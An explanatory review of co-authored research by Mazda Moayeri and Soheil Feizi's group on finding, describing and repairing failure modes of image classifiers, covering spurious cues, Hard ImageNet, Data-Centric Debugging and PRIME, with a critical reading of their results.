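# Mazda Moayeri's co-authored work on finding and fixing failure modes in vision models

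## Failure modes, spurious cues and the group's work up to 2022

Mazda Moayeri is a computer scientist who did his doctorate in Soheil Feizi's research group at the University of Maryland from September 2020 to January 2025. Much of his work concerns finding the kinds of image on which a vision model fails, describing those failures in words, and repairing the model with well-chosen data. He co-authored two papers from the group that propose methods for this, Data-Centric Debugging (2022) and PRIME (2023). Both follow earlier research, some of it his own, on why classifiers with high accuracy still make systematic mistakes.

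### How a high average hides errors

An image classifier is a model that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. Most of the research described here uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in a thousand classes such as "purse", "ski" and "howler monkey". Each class has about 1,300 images for training and 50 for validation, which means testing the model on images it did not train on. Class accuracy is the share of a class's test images that the model classifies correctly, and overall accuracy is the same share across all classes.

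To classify an image, a neural network first converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is the output of the second-to-last layer. The space of all possible embeddings is called the latent space. The final layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Researchers call each of these numbers a feature, and a feature often rises and falls with something recognisable in the image, such as flowers or a dog's collar. A vision-language model such as CLIP places both images and texts in one latent space, which makes it possible to compute how well a photograph matches the phrase "a cow on a beach".

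In his dissertation, *Trust through Transparency*, Moayeri (2025) uses cows to explain the problem. Most cows in a training set stand in pastures, so a classifier may learn to recognise a cow by the grass. It may then miss the cows of Corsica, which are often photographed on beaches. The grass is a spurious cue, something that often appears with an object but is not part of it. The beach cows are a subgroup, a subset of the class with a shared attribute. If the model does markedly worse on them than it does overall, they are a failure mode.

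Suppose that 96 of 100 test images show cows on grass and four show cows on sand, and that the model recognises all the cows on grass and none on sand. Its class accuracy is 96%, but it would find no cows for a user on a beach. Collecting more test images in the same way would not help, since they too would mostly show pastures.

### Finding failures through a second model

Sahil Singla, another of Feizi's doctoral students, worked on this problem during an internship at Microsoft Research. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) presented a method called Barlow. The paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. Neither Moayeri nor Feizi was an author, but the group's later work builds on the same idea.

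Finding what a model's errors have in common requires a description of each image beyond its class label. Paying people to write these descriptions is slow, and people may notice different features from those networks use. Singla and colleagues instead took the descriptions from a second network that had been adversarially trained. Adversarial training repeatedly searches for the small change to an image's pixels that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. The features of a network trained this way are much easier to visualise than those of an ordinary one. This auxiliary network supplies attributes of the images and need not resemble the model under test.

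Barlow starts from all the images of one class, or all the images that the model assigns to that class. It picks the twenty features that carry the most information about whether the model errs, then fits a decision tree, at most three questions deep, to separate errors from successes. Each branch defines a cluster of images. Whether a cluster is worth reporting depends on its error rate (the share of its images that the model gets wrong) and its error coverage (the share of all errors that fall inside it), since a cluster with a high error rate but few images would be of little use to an engineer. To learn what the deciding feature responds to, a person looks at the images that activate it most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and versions of the images altered to amplify it.

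A standard ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network) had an error rate of 30.9% on purses. Among the purse images on which one feature was weak, the rate was 41.8%, and this cluster contained 64% of all the errors on purses. In the visualisations, the feature appeared to respond to buckles. These figures imply that the cluster contained a little under half of the purses and that the error rate on the rest was about 21%, so a missing buckle was associated with about twice the error rate.

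A buckle is part of a purse, though, so it is not a spurious cue. Singla and colleagues call it an overemphasised feature, and they leave it to human experts to tell the two kinds of failure apart. Their method also shows only that weak buckle features and errors occur together, not that the missing buckle causes the errors. Its output is a threshold on a numbered feature, so a person still has to describe that feature in words.

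### Noise on the object, noise on the background

Damaging one part of an image and measuring how much accuracy falls is a more direct test of what a classifier relies on. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose, RIVAL10, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds* (2022). It contains about 26,000 ImageNet images in ten everyday classes such as bird, ship and truck. Paid workers outlined the object in each image and marked 18 attributes, such as wings or wheels.

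Using the outlines, the researchers added random noise to either only the object or only the background in each of roughly 5,000 test images. They repeated this ten times at each of seven noise levels, for a total of 350,000 trials per type of model. All the models scored above 90% on the clean images, so differences under noise did not simply reflect that some were better classifiers to begin with.

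The measure they introduced is relative foreground sensitivity, or RFS. Let *b* be the model's accuracy when the background is noisy, *f* its accuracy when the object is noisy, and *m* the mean of the two. Then

RFS = (b − f) / (2 × min(m, 1 − m)).

The numerator is positive when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background, which is the desired result. The denominator is the largest gap possible for the model's mean accuracy, so RFS runs from −1 to 1. A model that averages 95% cannot have a gap of more than ten points, because neither accuracy can exceed 100%. Without the correction, such a model would seem to make little use of the object merely because it tolerates noise well. A model with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise has an RFS of 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33.

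On average, the models depended more on the object than on the background. Surprisingly, adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group, much lower than ordinary ResNets. Earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to vulnerability to adversarial attacks, which suggested that training against such attacks might reduce that reliance. Networks trained with SimCLR, a method that learns from images without class labels, had the next lowest RFS. Unlike ResNets, vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, shifted their reliance towards the object as the noise increased.

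The effect of noise also varied greatly by class. For ships and birds, noise in the background often did more harm than noise on the object. To see why, Moayeri and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each region of an image contributed to the prediction, and ranked the images by how poorly the map matched the object's outline. The worst matches included ships that models classified by water and coastline, and birds that they classified by twigs and branches.

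However, saliency maps overlapped with the objects to a similar degree for models whose RFS differed widely. The researchers concluded that saliency may give an incomplete picture. The disagreement alone does not show which measure is at fault, but another experiment supports the noise test. When the researchers painted the backgrounds grey, the models with the lowest RFS, the adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR, lost the most accuracy.

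The result also matters for Barlow, which depends on an adversarially trained ResNet. If such a network relies heavily on surroundings, its features should contain many spurious cues, which makes it useful for finding them. But the cues it uses most may not matter to another model, so their effect on that model has to be tested separately.

### Recognising objects that are no longer there

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) started a large project in which people judged whether a class's most influential features in the adversarially trained network responded to the object itself or to something else. For 15 of ImageNet's thousand classes, all five features inspected responded to something else. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi then collected outlines of the objects in those classes for *Hard ImageNet*, presented at NeurIPS in 2022. The classes include ski, snorkel, sunglasses, dog sled,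 hockey puck and the space bar of a keyboard. The dataset has 19,097 training images and 750 validation images.

In the central experiment, the researchers removed the object from images and tested whether a classifier still predicted its class. They used three methods: painting the object grey, which leaves its silhouette; painting the whole rectangle around it grey, which hides the silhouette too; and covering the rectangle with a neighbouring piece of the same image. With each method, a DeiT, a type of vision transformer, still predicted the original class out of a thousand more than half the time. On the RIVAL10 images, with the same thousand classes, the rate was several times lower.

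Moayeri and colleagues also retrained the last layer of two models so that they chose only among the 15 classes. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Object present | Object grey | Rectangle grey | Rectangle covered with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT (small) | 96.8 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.3 | 75.9 | 69.4 | 67.4 |

Random guessing would give under 7%. The table shows that the surroundings are nearly enough to get the class right, so a model can score well without having learned what a ski is. The figures are less damning than they look, though, because a classifier cannot answer "none of these", and with 15 classes to choose from, "ski" is the sensible guess for a snowy slope with the skis erased. The comparison with RIVAL10 under a thousand classes is better evidence that something is unusual about these 15.

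The RFS results support the same conclusion. RFS was negative in many cases, meaning that noise on the background hurt more than noise on the object. The objects' small size may partly explain this, since equal noise per pixel puts much more total noise into the background. When the researchers equalised total noise between object and background, the retrained models had about the same RFS on both datasets at low noise levels, but in other cases the gap between the datasets remained.

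The researchers also think these classes are hard partly because the objects take up less of the image than those in RIVAL10 and are often off-centre. The standard preparation of ImageNet test images trims the edges, which removes the object entirely from some Hard ImageNet images. A model that predicts "hockey puck" for such an image is marked correct even though the puck has been cropped out. Howler monkeys and baseball players are larger and more central, and the researchers conjecture that these classes are hard because dense foliage and a green field are very easy to detect.

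*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), by another group, objects to this style of test because exact outlines are expensive, masking only the object leaves its shape visible, and masking a rectangle can hide an unrealistic amount of the image. It instead uses real photographs that contain the cue but not the object. Every model trained only on the standard thousand-class ImageNet was heavily influenced by spurious cues on these photographs too, so the broad finding does not depend on doctored images. It also extends beyond classifiers. *SpurLens* (2025) later used the Hard ImageNet outlines to test multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, and found that they still reported objects when the part of the image containing them had been withheld.

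Hard ImageNet also included a first attempt at repair. The researchers retrained only the final layer, either with noise on the backgrounds and a penalty on sensitivity to them, or on a subset that balanced images with strong and weak spurious cues. For the ResNet-50, combining the two lowered accuracy on images with the rectangle covered from 67.4% to 63.9%, where lower is better, but it also lowered accuracy on intact images by about three points. The gain is modest, since the model still names the missing object nearly two times in three. The researchers left retraining the whole network to others.

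### The case for automating the search

In his dissertation, Moayeri uses these results to make a general argument. He gives several reasons why the usual way to check that a technology is safe, which is to think of likely failures and test for each one, works badly for AI.

Training and test images usually come from the same source, so a correlation in one is likely to be present in the other. A model that relies on it will pass the test. To expose the fault, a tester must know about the correlation and have images that break it. But general-purpose models have more uses than anyone can list in advance, and they fail in unexpected ways. Even when someone has thought of a failure, gathering the right images by hand takes a lot of work.

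Hard ImageNet required about 22,800 outlines for just 15 of ImageNet's thousand classes. That total covers the training images and the validation images, each of which workers outlined five times to allow for mistakes. Nobody is going to do that much work to audit every class for every possible cue.

Moayeri proposes using auxiliary models to do much of the search for failure modes. They can sort and describe large numbers of existing images, revealing the subsets on which a model struggles without a new benchmark for each suspected failure. Once such a subset is known, he adds, the model can sometimes be improved simply by tuning it on that subset.

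The experiments above support the first half of this argument well. The second half assumes that auxiliary models are accurate enough about the things that matter, which has to be judged method by method. An auxiliary model that cannot tell sand from grass will never find the beach cows, and it would be easy to mistake the lack of findings for a lack of failures. Finding a spurious cue also does not by itself show that a model would be better without it. The RIVAL10 paper cites work showing that removing such cues can lower accuracy and harm some groups more than others.

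The dissertation appears to be Moayeri's latest general statement of these views. It presents ten papers that he led, including RIVAL10, Hard ImageNet and Spuriosity Rankings, a later method for sorting images by their spurious cues. It also has a short chapter on PRIME, "where I advised as a later author". Keivan Rezaei led that paper, with Mehrdad Saberi as second author, Moayeri third and Feizi last. The dissertation has no chapter on Data-Centric Debugging, on which Moayeri is third of four authors, after Singla and Atoosa Malemir Chegini and before Feizi.

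## Fixing errors with similar images from the web, 2022 to 2024

Retraining a classifier to correct its errors requires more images like the ones it misclassifies, and these may be scarce. A hospital may discover that its model misreads scans from another hospital, yet have only a few of those scans, and a network trained on so few may memorise them. In *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) proposed using each misclassified image as a search query to retrieve similar images from a large collection with unreliable labels, then adding those images to the training set.

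### From one error to 46 new training images

The researchers used ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs for ImageNet's thousand classes. They picked 160 classes in which twenty accurate models all missed at least three images from one part of that set. They wanted to repair a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its 1,031 errors in those classes on that part of ImageNet-V2 became the seed set, which guides the search. Its 719 errors on the rest of ImageNet-V2 became the held-out set, used only to test the repaired model.

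The pool came from Flickr. For every synonym of a class name, the researchers took the first 30,000 search results, then dropped any image that appeared under more than one class. This left 952,951 images, each labelled only by its search term. These labels are weak because a photograph found under "king snake" may not contain a snake.

A pool like this might also contain copies of the test images, which would make the repair look better than it is. The researchers therefore set a minimum distance for each class *i*:

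τ(i) = min ‖Φ(x) − Φ(z)‖², over all ImageNet training images x and test images z of class i.

Here Φ(x) is the embedding of image x. The squared distance between two embeddings is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. For (1, 2) and (4, 6), it is 9 + 16 = 25. A pool image stayed only if it was further than τ(i) from every evaluation image of its class, including the seed and held-out images. The embeddings for this step came from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because an ordinary network can give very different embeddings to two images that look identical.

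The filter removed 929 images. It guarantees only that the pool is no closer to the test images than ImageNet's training set is to its test set. If a class has near-duplicates across those two sets, its threshold is close to zero and more near-duplicates can get through.

The next step matches seed images with pool images of the same class:

1. Compute the distance between every seed image and every pool image.
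2. Take the closest pair and assign that pool image to that seed image.
3. Remove the pool image, so that no other seed image can claim it.
4. Once a seed image has its full quota, remove it too, and continue until all quotas are full.

Without the third step, seed images that resemble each other would share neighbours and add fewer new images. In a first pass, the researchers set aside four images per seed image for validation. In a second, they collected 46 per seed image for training, 47,426 in total. They had to restrict the search to one class because searching the whole pool for neighbours of a king snake returned pictures without king snakes. Finally, they trained a new ResNet-50 on ImageNet plus the retrieved images.

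Using one layer's output as the embedding also makes the search faster. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 numbers, while LPIPS, an established measure of visual similarity, uses 484,992. Searching a million images took 4.8 seconds with the ResNet-50 embedding and 19 minutes with LPIPS.

### Which embeddings keep the setting

The search is useful only if it finds images of the same object in the same setting, such as other frogs in snow for a photograph of a frog in snow. To choose an embedding, Singla and colleagues used FOCUS, a dataset in which each photograph has one label for the object and another for the setting, such as snow, night or indoors. They found the 25 nearest neighbours of every image under four networks and measured separately how often the neighbours had the same object and the same setting as the original image.

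All four networks kept the object far more often than the setting. DINO ViT-S/8, a vision transformer trained without class labels, was best at both, and the researchers used it for their main result.

The choice of embedding model mattered less for the repair. Accuracy on the held-out images was 29.62% with DINO ViT-S/8 and 28.09% with an ordinary ResNet-50, a difference of 11 images. A second DINO model, with larger patches, reached 26.98%, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 26.84%. The ordinary ResNet-50 was the faulty model itself, so its embeddings worked nearly as well for finding new training data as those of the best auxiliary model.

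### How much of the repair is real

The version presented at the WACV conference in 2024 compares retrieval with several other ways of using extra data. The table gives the main results from Singla and colleagues, with the counts of errors fixed and correct answers lost calculated from their percentages. These counts refer to the 1,668 images of the 160 classes that the held-out errors came from. The original model had classified 949 of these images correctly.

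| Extra training data | Held-out accuracy | Errors fixed (of 719) | Correct answers lost (of 949) | ImageNet accuracy, 160 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 62.89% |
| Seed images only | 15.58% | 112 | 119 | 63.78% |
| 47,426 random pool images | 20.17% | 145 | 113 | 63.91% |
| Pool, semi-supervised | 21.97% | 158 | 168 | 51.22% |
| Whole pool | 23.09% | 166 | 217 | 49.22% |
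| Seed images, fine-tuning | 24.05% | 173 | 177 | 59.66% |
| A billion images with hashtags | 24.20% | 174 | 147 | 63.96% |
| 47,426 retrieved images | 29.62% | 213 | 97 | 64.62% |

Adding the whole pool lowered ImageNet accuracy on these classes by almost 14 points. The researchers had weighted the images so that each class counted as much as before, which suggests that the poor labels caused the drop, rather than the number of new images.

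The abstract's claimed gain of 9.45 points over baselines that preserve accuracy on the ordinary test set is the gap between retrieved and random images. The gain is 6.53 points over the whole pool and 5.42 over the strongest baseline, a model that also learned from a billion social media images. That baseline preserves ImageNet accuracy too, so the abstract's claim no longer fits the results in the 2024 version, which includes it. Random images are still the fairest comparison for judging the search, because they come from the same pool and match the retrieved images in number and class.

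The original model scores 0% in the first row because the held-out set consists only of images it got wrong. Two networks trained on the same data often disagree about borderline images, so retraining alone would correct some of these errors. Neither version of the paper includes a model retrained on unchanged data, which would measure this effect.

The closest substitute, the model that received only the seed images, fixed 112 errors but introduced 119 new ones, so its 15.58% on the held-out set does not reflect an overall improvement. Retrieval fixed 213 errors and introduced 97, raising accuracy on all 1,668 images from 56.89% to 63.85%. Random images raised it to 58.81%. Retrieval's five-point advantage over random images is better evidence for the method than the held-out figure, because it accounts for new errors as well as fixed ones.

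Retrieval also worked better for classes with more images in the pool, while random selection did not. One would expect this if a larger pool contains closer matches. However, the paper reports no repeated training runs, so small differences, such as those between embeddings, may be due to chance.

The held-out images also differ somewhat from the seed images, although the paper treats both as samples from one distribution. Across all thousand classes, the original model scored 63.70% on the part of ImageNet-V2 that supplied the seed images and 76.12% on the rest. The repair therefore carried over to a somewhat different and easier set of photographs.

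In the appendix to the 2022 version, Singla and colleagues repeated the experiment on a harder set of images, which all twenty models had misclassified. Of the 264 held-out images, retrieval corrected only 22 (8.33%), compared with 21 (7.95%) for the whole pool and 8 (3.03%) for random images. The low score for random images suggests that luck plays a smaller part when every model makes the same error. Unlike the whole pool, retrieval did not greatly reduce accuracy elsewhere.

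The method also doesn't describe what was wrong. Its "error distribution" is all the model's errors in 160 classes, which may include many failure modes as well as isolated mistakes. An engineer learns that accuracy on frying pans has improved, but not whether the model had struggled with unusual pans, unusual kitchens or something else. Images that are close in latent space also may not share a property anyone could name, a problem that PRIME later examined.

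### Describing the failure, then generating images

In *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, Chegini and Feizi (2023), two of the co-authors, tried to supply the missing description. They asked ChatGPT in which uncommon backgrounds each class might appear. For a Siberian husky, the answers included caves and jungle canopies. They then used CLIP to find the listed background that best matched each misclassified seed image. They put the most frequent matches for each class into prompts for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, and retrained only the classifier's final layer on a mixture of real and generated images.

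For a ResNet-50, accuracy on held-out errors rose from zero to 27.17%. With images generated from the class name alone, it reached 10.72%. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose from 76.31% to 76.71%. These figures cannot be compared with those for retrieval because the held-out images and the training procedure differ.

The experiment does not establish Chegini and Feizi's inference that wrong associations with backgrounds cause more than 21% of the errors in their held-out sets. CLIP must pick from a list of unusual backgrounds even when the real one is ordinary, and more varied generated pictures might help even if the diagnosis is wrong. A fairer control would use backgrounds drawn at random from ChatGPT's list. Their claim that every model gained more than about 21 points is also wrong, since their appendix lists a DenseNet-121 that reached 15.92% and a SwAV model that reached 12.74%.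 The DINO models' baseline figures on the seed and held-out sets are identical to those of some of the ResNets, which looks like a copying error.

Models in the same family fail on similar images, with their errors typically overlapping by more than 80%. Images generated from one model's errors could therefore help repair the others. This shared repair fixed more than three quarters of the errors that repairing each model individually fixed.

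### Retrieved or generated?

Generating images avoids the need to find photographs of a rare combination, but the generated images may contain errors that matter. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuning CLIP on images from Stable Diffusion with fine-tuning it on photographs retrieved from LAION-2B, the collection of two billion captioned images on which Stable Diffusion was trained. Because both kinds of data originated in LAION-2B, the experiment tested whether the generator added anything useful.

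On a test of recognising aircraft models, CLIP started at 64.9%. It reached 68.7% with 139,000 generated images and 82.7% with the same number of retrieved photographs. It took about 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Retrieved images matched or outperformed generated ones across all five benchmarks.

Training on generated images works less well than training on real ones partly because the generator gets details wrong. Some pictures of an Airbus A320 had the wrong arrangement of engines or wheels, a serious problem when such details define the class. Geng and colleagues also passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion, which added its visual flaws but left the content largely intact. Training on these altered photographs worked less well than using the originals but better than using fully generated images, so both the flaws and the content matter. Filtering with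 CLIP did not solve the problem, because it scored generated images, including pictures of flutes that were obviously wrong to a person, higher on average than real ones.

The result favours the approach of *Data-Centric Debugging*, but it may not apply to failure modes. Geng and colleagues searched for images of whole classes, whereas a failure mode may involve a combination that hardly exists in the pool. They suggest generating images of these missing combinations.

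Later results are mixed. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on real ImageNet images scored 73.0% on real test images. The same architecture scored 45.5% when trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and only 19.3% and 9.9% when trained on images from two newer generators, Flux-dev and Qwen respectively. The Qwen-trained network scored 97.9% on test images generated by Qwen, so it had learned its training data well, but what it learned transferred poorly to real photographs.

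By contrast, *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) describes a way of generating training data that worked better than real images on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, two test sets made up mostly of drawings and other renditions. In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), which uses a multimodal language model's errors to build training data, generated images generally worked about as well as real ones. Answering questions about a scene may depend less on exact details than telling one aircraft from another does.

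### Newer repairs and a stricter test

Several later methods edit or generate images to address a named failure. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) change one or more attributes of an existing training photograph, such as a person's hair colour and facial expression, and try to leave the rest unchanged. A multimodal language model then checks that each edited image has the intended attributes and still fits its label. Xu and colleagues contrast this method with *Data-Centric Debugging*, which they wrongly describe as computing a "failure direction", but they do not compare the two experimentally.

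On ten ImageNet classes, adding 100 edited images raised a ResNet's accuracy from 71.81% to 74.08%. On pink objects, one of the weak subgroups, accuracy rose from 69.90% to 74.76%, a gain of five images (from 72 to 77 correct out of 103). Xu and colleagues used the same validation images to find the weak subgroups and to measure the repair. A subgroup chosen for its unusually low score tends to improve on retraining anyway, and using separate seed and held-out sets helps guard against this.

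Other researchers want to bring people back into the process. At the AAAI conference in 2026, Chai, Qi and colleagues, in *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment*, criticised automatic methods, including *Data-Centric Debugging*, for relying on local, pixel-level explanations that people cannot understand. The criticism about pixels does not apply to *Data-Centric Debugging*, which compares embeddings of whole images, but the complaint that people cannot understand its diagnosis is fair.

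In their own method, paid workers look at a misclassified scene and name both the object that misled the model and one that should have helped. A generator then produces scenes containing the helpful object. Adding 1,500 images raised accuracy on 12 kinds of indoor scene from 86.75% to 89.92%, compared with 87.11% for images chosen by similarity search. Most of the gain disappeared without a further step that selects among the generated images, so the workers' descriptions alone do not explain it. *HiBug2* (2025), which finds and names groups of errors, notes that the procedures of such methods differ so much that fair comparison is difficult without a standard benchmark.

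The same cycle of diagnosing errors and training on targeted data is now used on language models too. In *Programming with Data* (2026), a language model diagnoses each error, and the diagnosis determines what new training text to generate. Training mixes the new text with some of the original data so that the model retains what it had already learned.

In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) examined how to judge such repairs. They collected errors that a multimodal language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, made on pairs of yes-or-no questions about images. Of 100 apparent errors they sampled, 37 had a wrong label, 18 were ambiguous, and only 45 were clear mistakes by the model. After training on errors that passed a check by three other models, the model answered 82.8% of held-out error pairs correctly, up from 10.0%.

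On pairs chosen without regard to errors, accuracy rose much less, from 87.4% to 92.4%. Training on randomly chosen pairs that had passed the same check gave 92.0%, so selecting the model's errors added almost nothing on these pairs. On questions with a negation, such as whether there is no toaster in the picture, the repaired model solved 88.9% of held-out error pairs, but its accuracy on unselected pairs fell from 88.7% to 79.7%.

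*Data-Centric Debugging* reports no comparable audit of the labels on its seed and held-out images, so some predictions counted as errors may have been correct. Its comparison with unselected images is stronger, since retrieval kept its five-point lead over random selection.

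## Describing failures in words with PRIME, 2023 to 2024

*Data-Centric Debugging* searches by distance in latent space, so it can repair a model without anyone learning what was wrong with it. An engineer who knows that a classifier struggles with foxes in dry grass can also, for example, collect photographs of that scene or warn users. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023), with Moayeri as third author, proposed a way to find descriptions of such failures in words automatically.

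### Clusters first, words second

PRIME reversed the order of two methods from 2022. DOMINO, by Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues, looks for groups of images that are close together in CLIP's latent space and cause the model to make similar mistakes. According to *ConceptScope* (2025), DOMINO fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats data as a mix of several bell-shaped distributions, to the images' embeddings, true labels and predictions. It then picks the words whose embeddings are most similar to each cluster.

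The other method, from *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain et al., 2023; first released in 2022), trains a linear classifier for each class to separate the embeddings of images the model gets wrong from those it gets right. The classifier gives a direction in latent space along which images become harder for the model, and captions whose embeddings align with that direction describe the failure. Jain et al. also generated images of the hard cases to help repair the model, while PRIME only diagnoses failures.

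Both methods work well only if images that are close in latent space share something a person could name. Rezaei and colleagues tested this by measuring distances between CLIP embeddings of images in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. Pairs sharing at least five attributes were further apart than a random pair 34% of the time, and this fell to 25% for pairs sharing at least seven. The figure would be 50% if shared attributes had no bearing on distance. In a set of bird photographs with 312 attributes, pairs sharing at least 24 were further apart than a random pair 12% of the time.

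Distance therefore reflects shared attributes only loosely. The test is weak evidence about clusters, because a cluster consists of near neighbours rather than arbitrary pairs. In a second experiment, an average of 3.56 attributes appeared in at least 70% of a face's 50 nearest neighbours. When the researchers chose images by their attributes instead, they could find 50 that had an average of 7.55 attributes in common with the face. The second number is high by design, but it shows that a search by distance misses many faces with more in common.

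DOMINO's captions are often strange. Those for groups of fox photographs included "a photo of the titanic sinking" and "a photo of oil shale". *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) also reports that DOMINO's descriptions can be too generic to be useful. In the paper's experiments, DOMINO's top group contained 64% of the objects a model had missed, too broad a group to act on.

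### Words first

PRIME first uses the Recognize Anything Model to tag every image with words such as "grass", "orange" and "walking". *Recognize Anything* (2023) describes a version of the model trained on 14 million images and notes that users can change the list of tags it can assign. PRIME then drops tags that appear in fewer than 50, 100 or 200 images, depending on the size of the dataset, which leaves about a hundred tags per class.

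Next, it tries every set of up to four tags. For a set *S* of *n* tags, let *I*(*S*) be the images of the class that carry all the tags in *S*, and *A*(*S*) the model's accuracy on them. Let *A*(class) be its accuracy on the whole class. PRIME reports *S* as a failure mode if it meets three conditions:

1. |*I*(*S*)| ≥ *s*: the group contains at least *s* images.
2. *A*(*S*) ≤ *A*(class) − *a*: accuracy is at least *a* points below that of the class.
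3. *A*(*S* without *t*) ≥ *A*(*S*) + *b*ₙ for every tag *t* in *S*: dropping any tag gives an easier group.

The usual settings are *a* = 30 points, with *b*₂ = 10, *b*₃ = 5 and *b*₄ = 2.5 points. The minimum group size *s* is 30 for Living17, a dataset of animal photographs in 17 broad classes, and 100 for some other datasets. The third condition keeps descriptions short. If foxes in snow were just as hard to classify with or without a tree, PRIME would leave out "tree".

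A hundred tags form about 4.1 million sets of up to four, nearly all with exactly four. Most sets match too few images to qualify. The search of Living17's 88,400 images took under five minutes and found 132 failure modes, of which 36 had one tag, 68 had two, 24 had three and 4 had four.

### Apes hanging from branches

One of these failure modes combines the tags "hang", "branch" and "black" in the class "ape". In the images PRIME searched, the model's accuracy was 86.23% on all apes and 41.88% on apes with all three tags. Rezaei and colleagues then checked the combination on images that had played no part in the search:

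| Tags on the image | Accuracy on unseen apes |
|---|---|
| black | 73.21% |
| hang | 70.09% |
| branch | 69.23% |
| hang, branch | 56.33% |
| hang, black | 56.25% |
| branch, black | 54.67% |
| hang, branch, black | 41.18% |

Each added tag narrows the images to a harder group. The images tagged "hang" include those with all three tags, so accuracy on the remaining images of hanging apes must be above 70.09%. A method that examined one word at a time would find three moderate problems but miss the severe one that appears when all three tags are combined.

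Across the three-tag failure modes on Living17, accuracy on unseen images also fell further when more of the tags were present, by an average of 8.18 points with one tag, 17.13 with two and 26.82 with all three. PRIME's third condition guarantees this kind of pattern in the images PRIME searches, but not in new ones.

### Do the failures recur on new images?

On Living17, 86.01% of the 132 failure modes showed a drop of at least 25 points on unseen images. For a classifier that judged whether CelebA faces were young or old, 79.31% of failure modes showed a drop of at least 20 points. DOMINO's failures carried over less well when the researchers used its captions to retrieve unseen images. Because the unseen images came from the same distribution as the searched ones, these results show that the failures are repeatable but don't show whether they would occur in a new setting.

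A search through four million sets will also turn up some groups that look hard by chance, and PRIME makes no statistical correction for this. As a rough estimate, suppose every set matched exactly 30 apes drawn at random. A 30-point drop would require at least 14 errors, which has a probability of about 1 in 70,000, so around 60 of the four million sets would pass the second condition by chance. With 60 apes per set, the expected number would be well below one.

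The real number of chance findings is probably much lower than 60, since few sets match even 30 images and the third condition removes some that would otherwise pass by chance. Any that remain should be mostly small groups, which fits the finding that failure modes carried over better when the researchers required larger groups and bigger drops. The unseen images show that most of the list is real, and a user could also discard the entries that don't recur in such images.

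Rezaei and colleagues also tested generated images. For most Living17 classes, they picked two failure modes and two tag sets on which the classifier had been 100% accurate. ChatGPT turned the tags into captions, and a diffusion model fine-tuned on Living17 produced 50 images for each. The classifier generally did worse on images of the failure modes. However, this compares its worst groups with its best, so the gap looks larger than it would against ordinary images of the class.

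Some failure modes in the paper's appendix do not meet its stated conditions. Accuracy on cats tagged "hide" and "stand" is 82.50%, only seven points below the 89.58% for all cats. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds, the model recognised 33% of waterbirds, so a group would need an accuracy of 3% or less to qualify, but the listed groups range from 6.67% to 16.67%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The figures may come from unseen images, where drops tend to shrink, or from a run with a lower threshold.

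### Scoring the descriptions

To compare descriptions, Rezaei and colleagues used a vision-language model such as CLIP to measure how well each image matched the words for its group. The similarity of image *x* and text *t* is

sim(*x*, *t*) = *f*(*x*) · *g*(*t*),

where *f*(*x*) and *g*(*t*) are their embeddings, scaled to length 1. The researchers computed three scores from this:

- The mean similarity within a group shows how well the words fit its images, so higher is better.
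- The standard deviation shows how evenly they fit, so lower is better.
- The AUROC is the probability that a random image from the group matches the words better than a random image of the same class from outside it. Guessing would give 0.5.

PRIME did better than DOMINO on all three. The comparison uses CLIP similarity, although the paper questions the reliability of distances in CLIP's latent space. This choice should favour DOMINO, which selects its captions to maximise the same similarity.

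Another weakness of the comparison is that PRIME's descriptions always include the class name, whereas the DOMINO captions shown in the paper often do not. The word "fox" alone would raise a description's similarity to pictures of foxes. The AUROC is the fairest of the three scores in this respect because it compares images of the same class.

Jain et al.'s method did slightly better than PRIME on CelebA. Rezaei and colleagues point out that this method relied on a detailed list of words people had compiled for that dataset, which is why they compared the two methods on only two datasets. The result suggests that a good vocabulary can matter as much as the order of the steps.

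These scores also measure only how well the words fit a group, not whether the group matters. *What Could Go Wrong?* (Csurka et al., 2024) later formally defined the task of explaining a model's errors in language and proposed its own metrics for comparing methods.

### When the tags are wrong

PRIME's descriptions depend on the accuracy of its tags. Rezaei and colleagues checked 55 tags on 100 butterfly photographs. On average, 86.85% of the tags the tagging model assigned were correct (its precision), and it found 81.85% of the tags that applied (its recall). If errors were independent, all three tags would be correct for only about 66% of the images in a three-tag group. Butterflies are also a poor test because the classifier recognised nearly all of them, and the tagger may be less reliable on the dark or cluttered images where classifiers fail.

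A tag may also be correct for an image but describe something other than its main subject. The classifier recognised 81.96% of foxes but only 35.29% of those tagged "zoo" and "white", and "white" could describe the fox or something behind it. Rezaei and colleagues therefore report lists of tags rather than sentences. The exception is the generated images, for which ChatGPT turned "gray" and "water" into "a photo of a gray bear in water".

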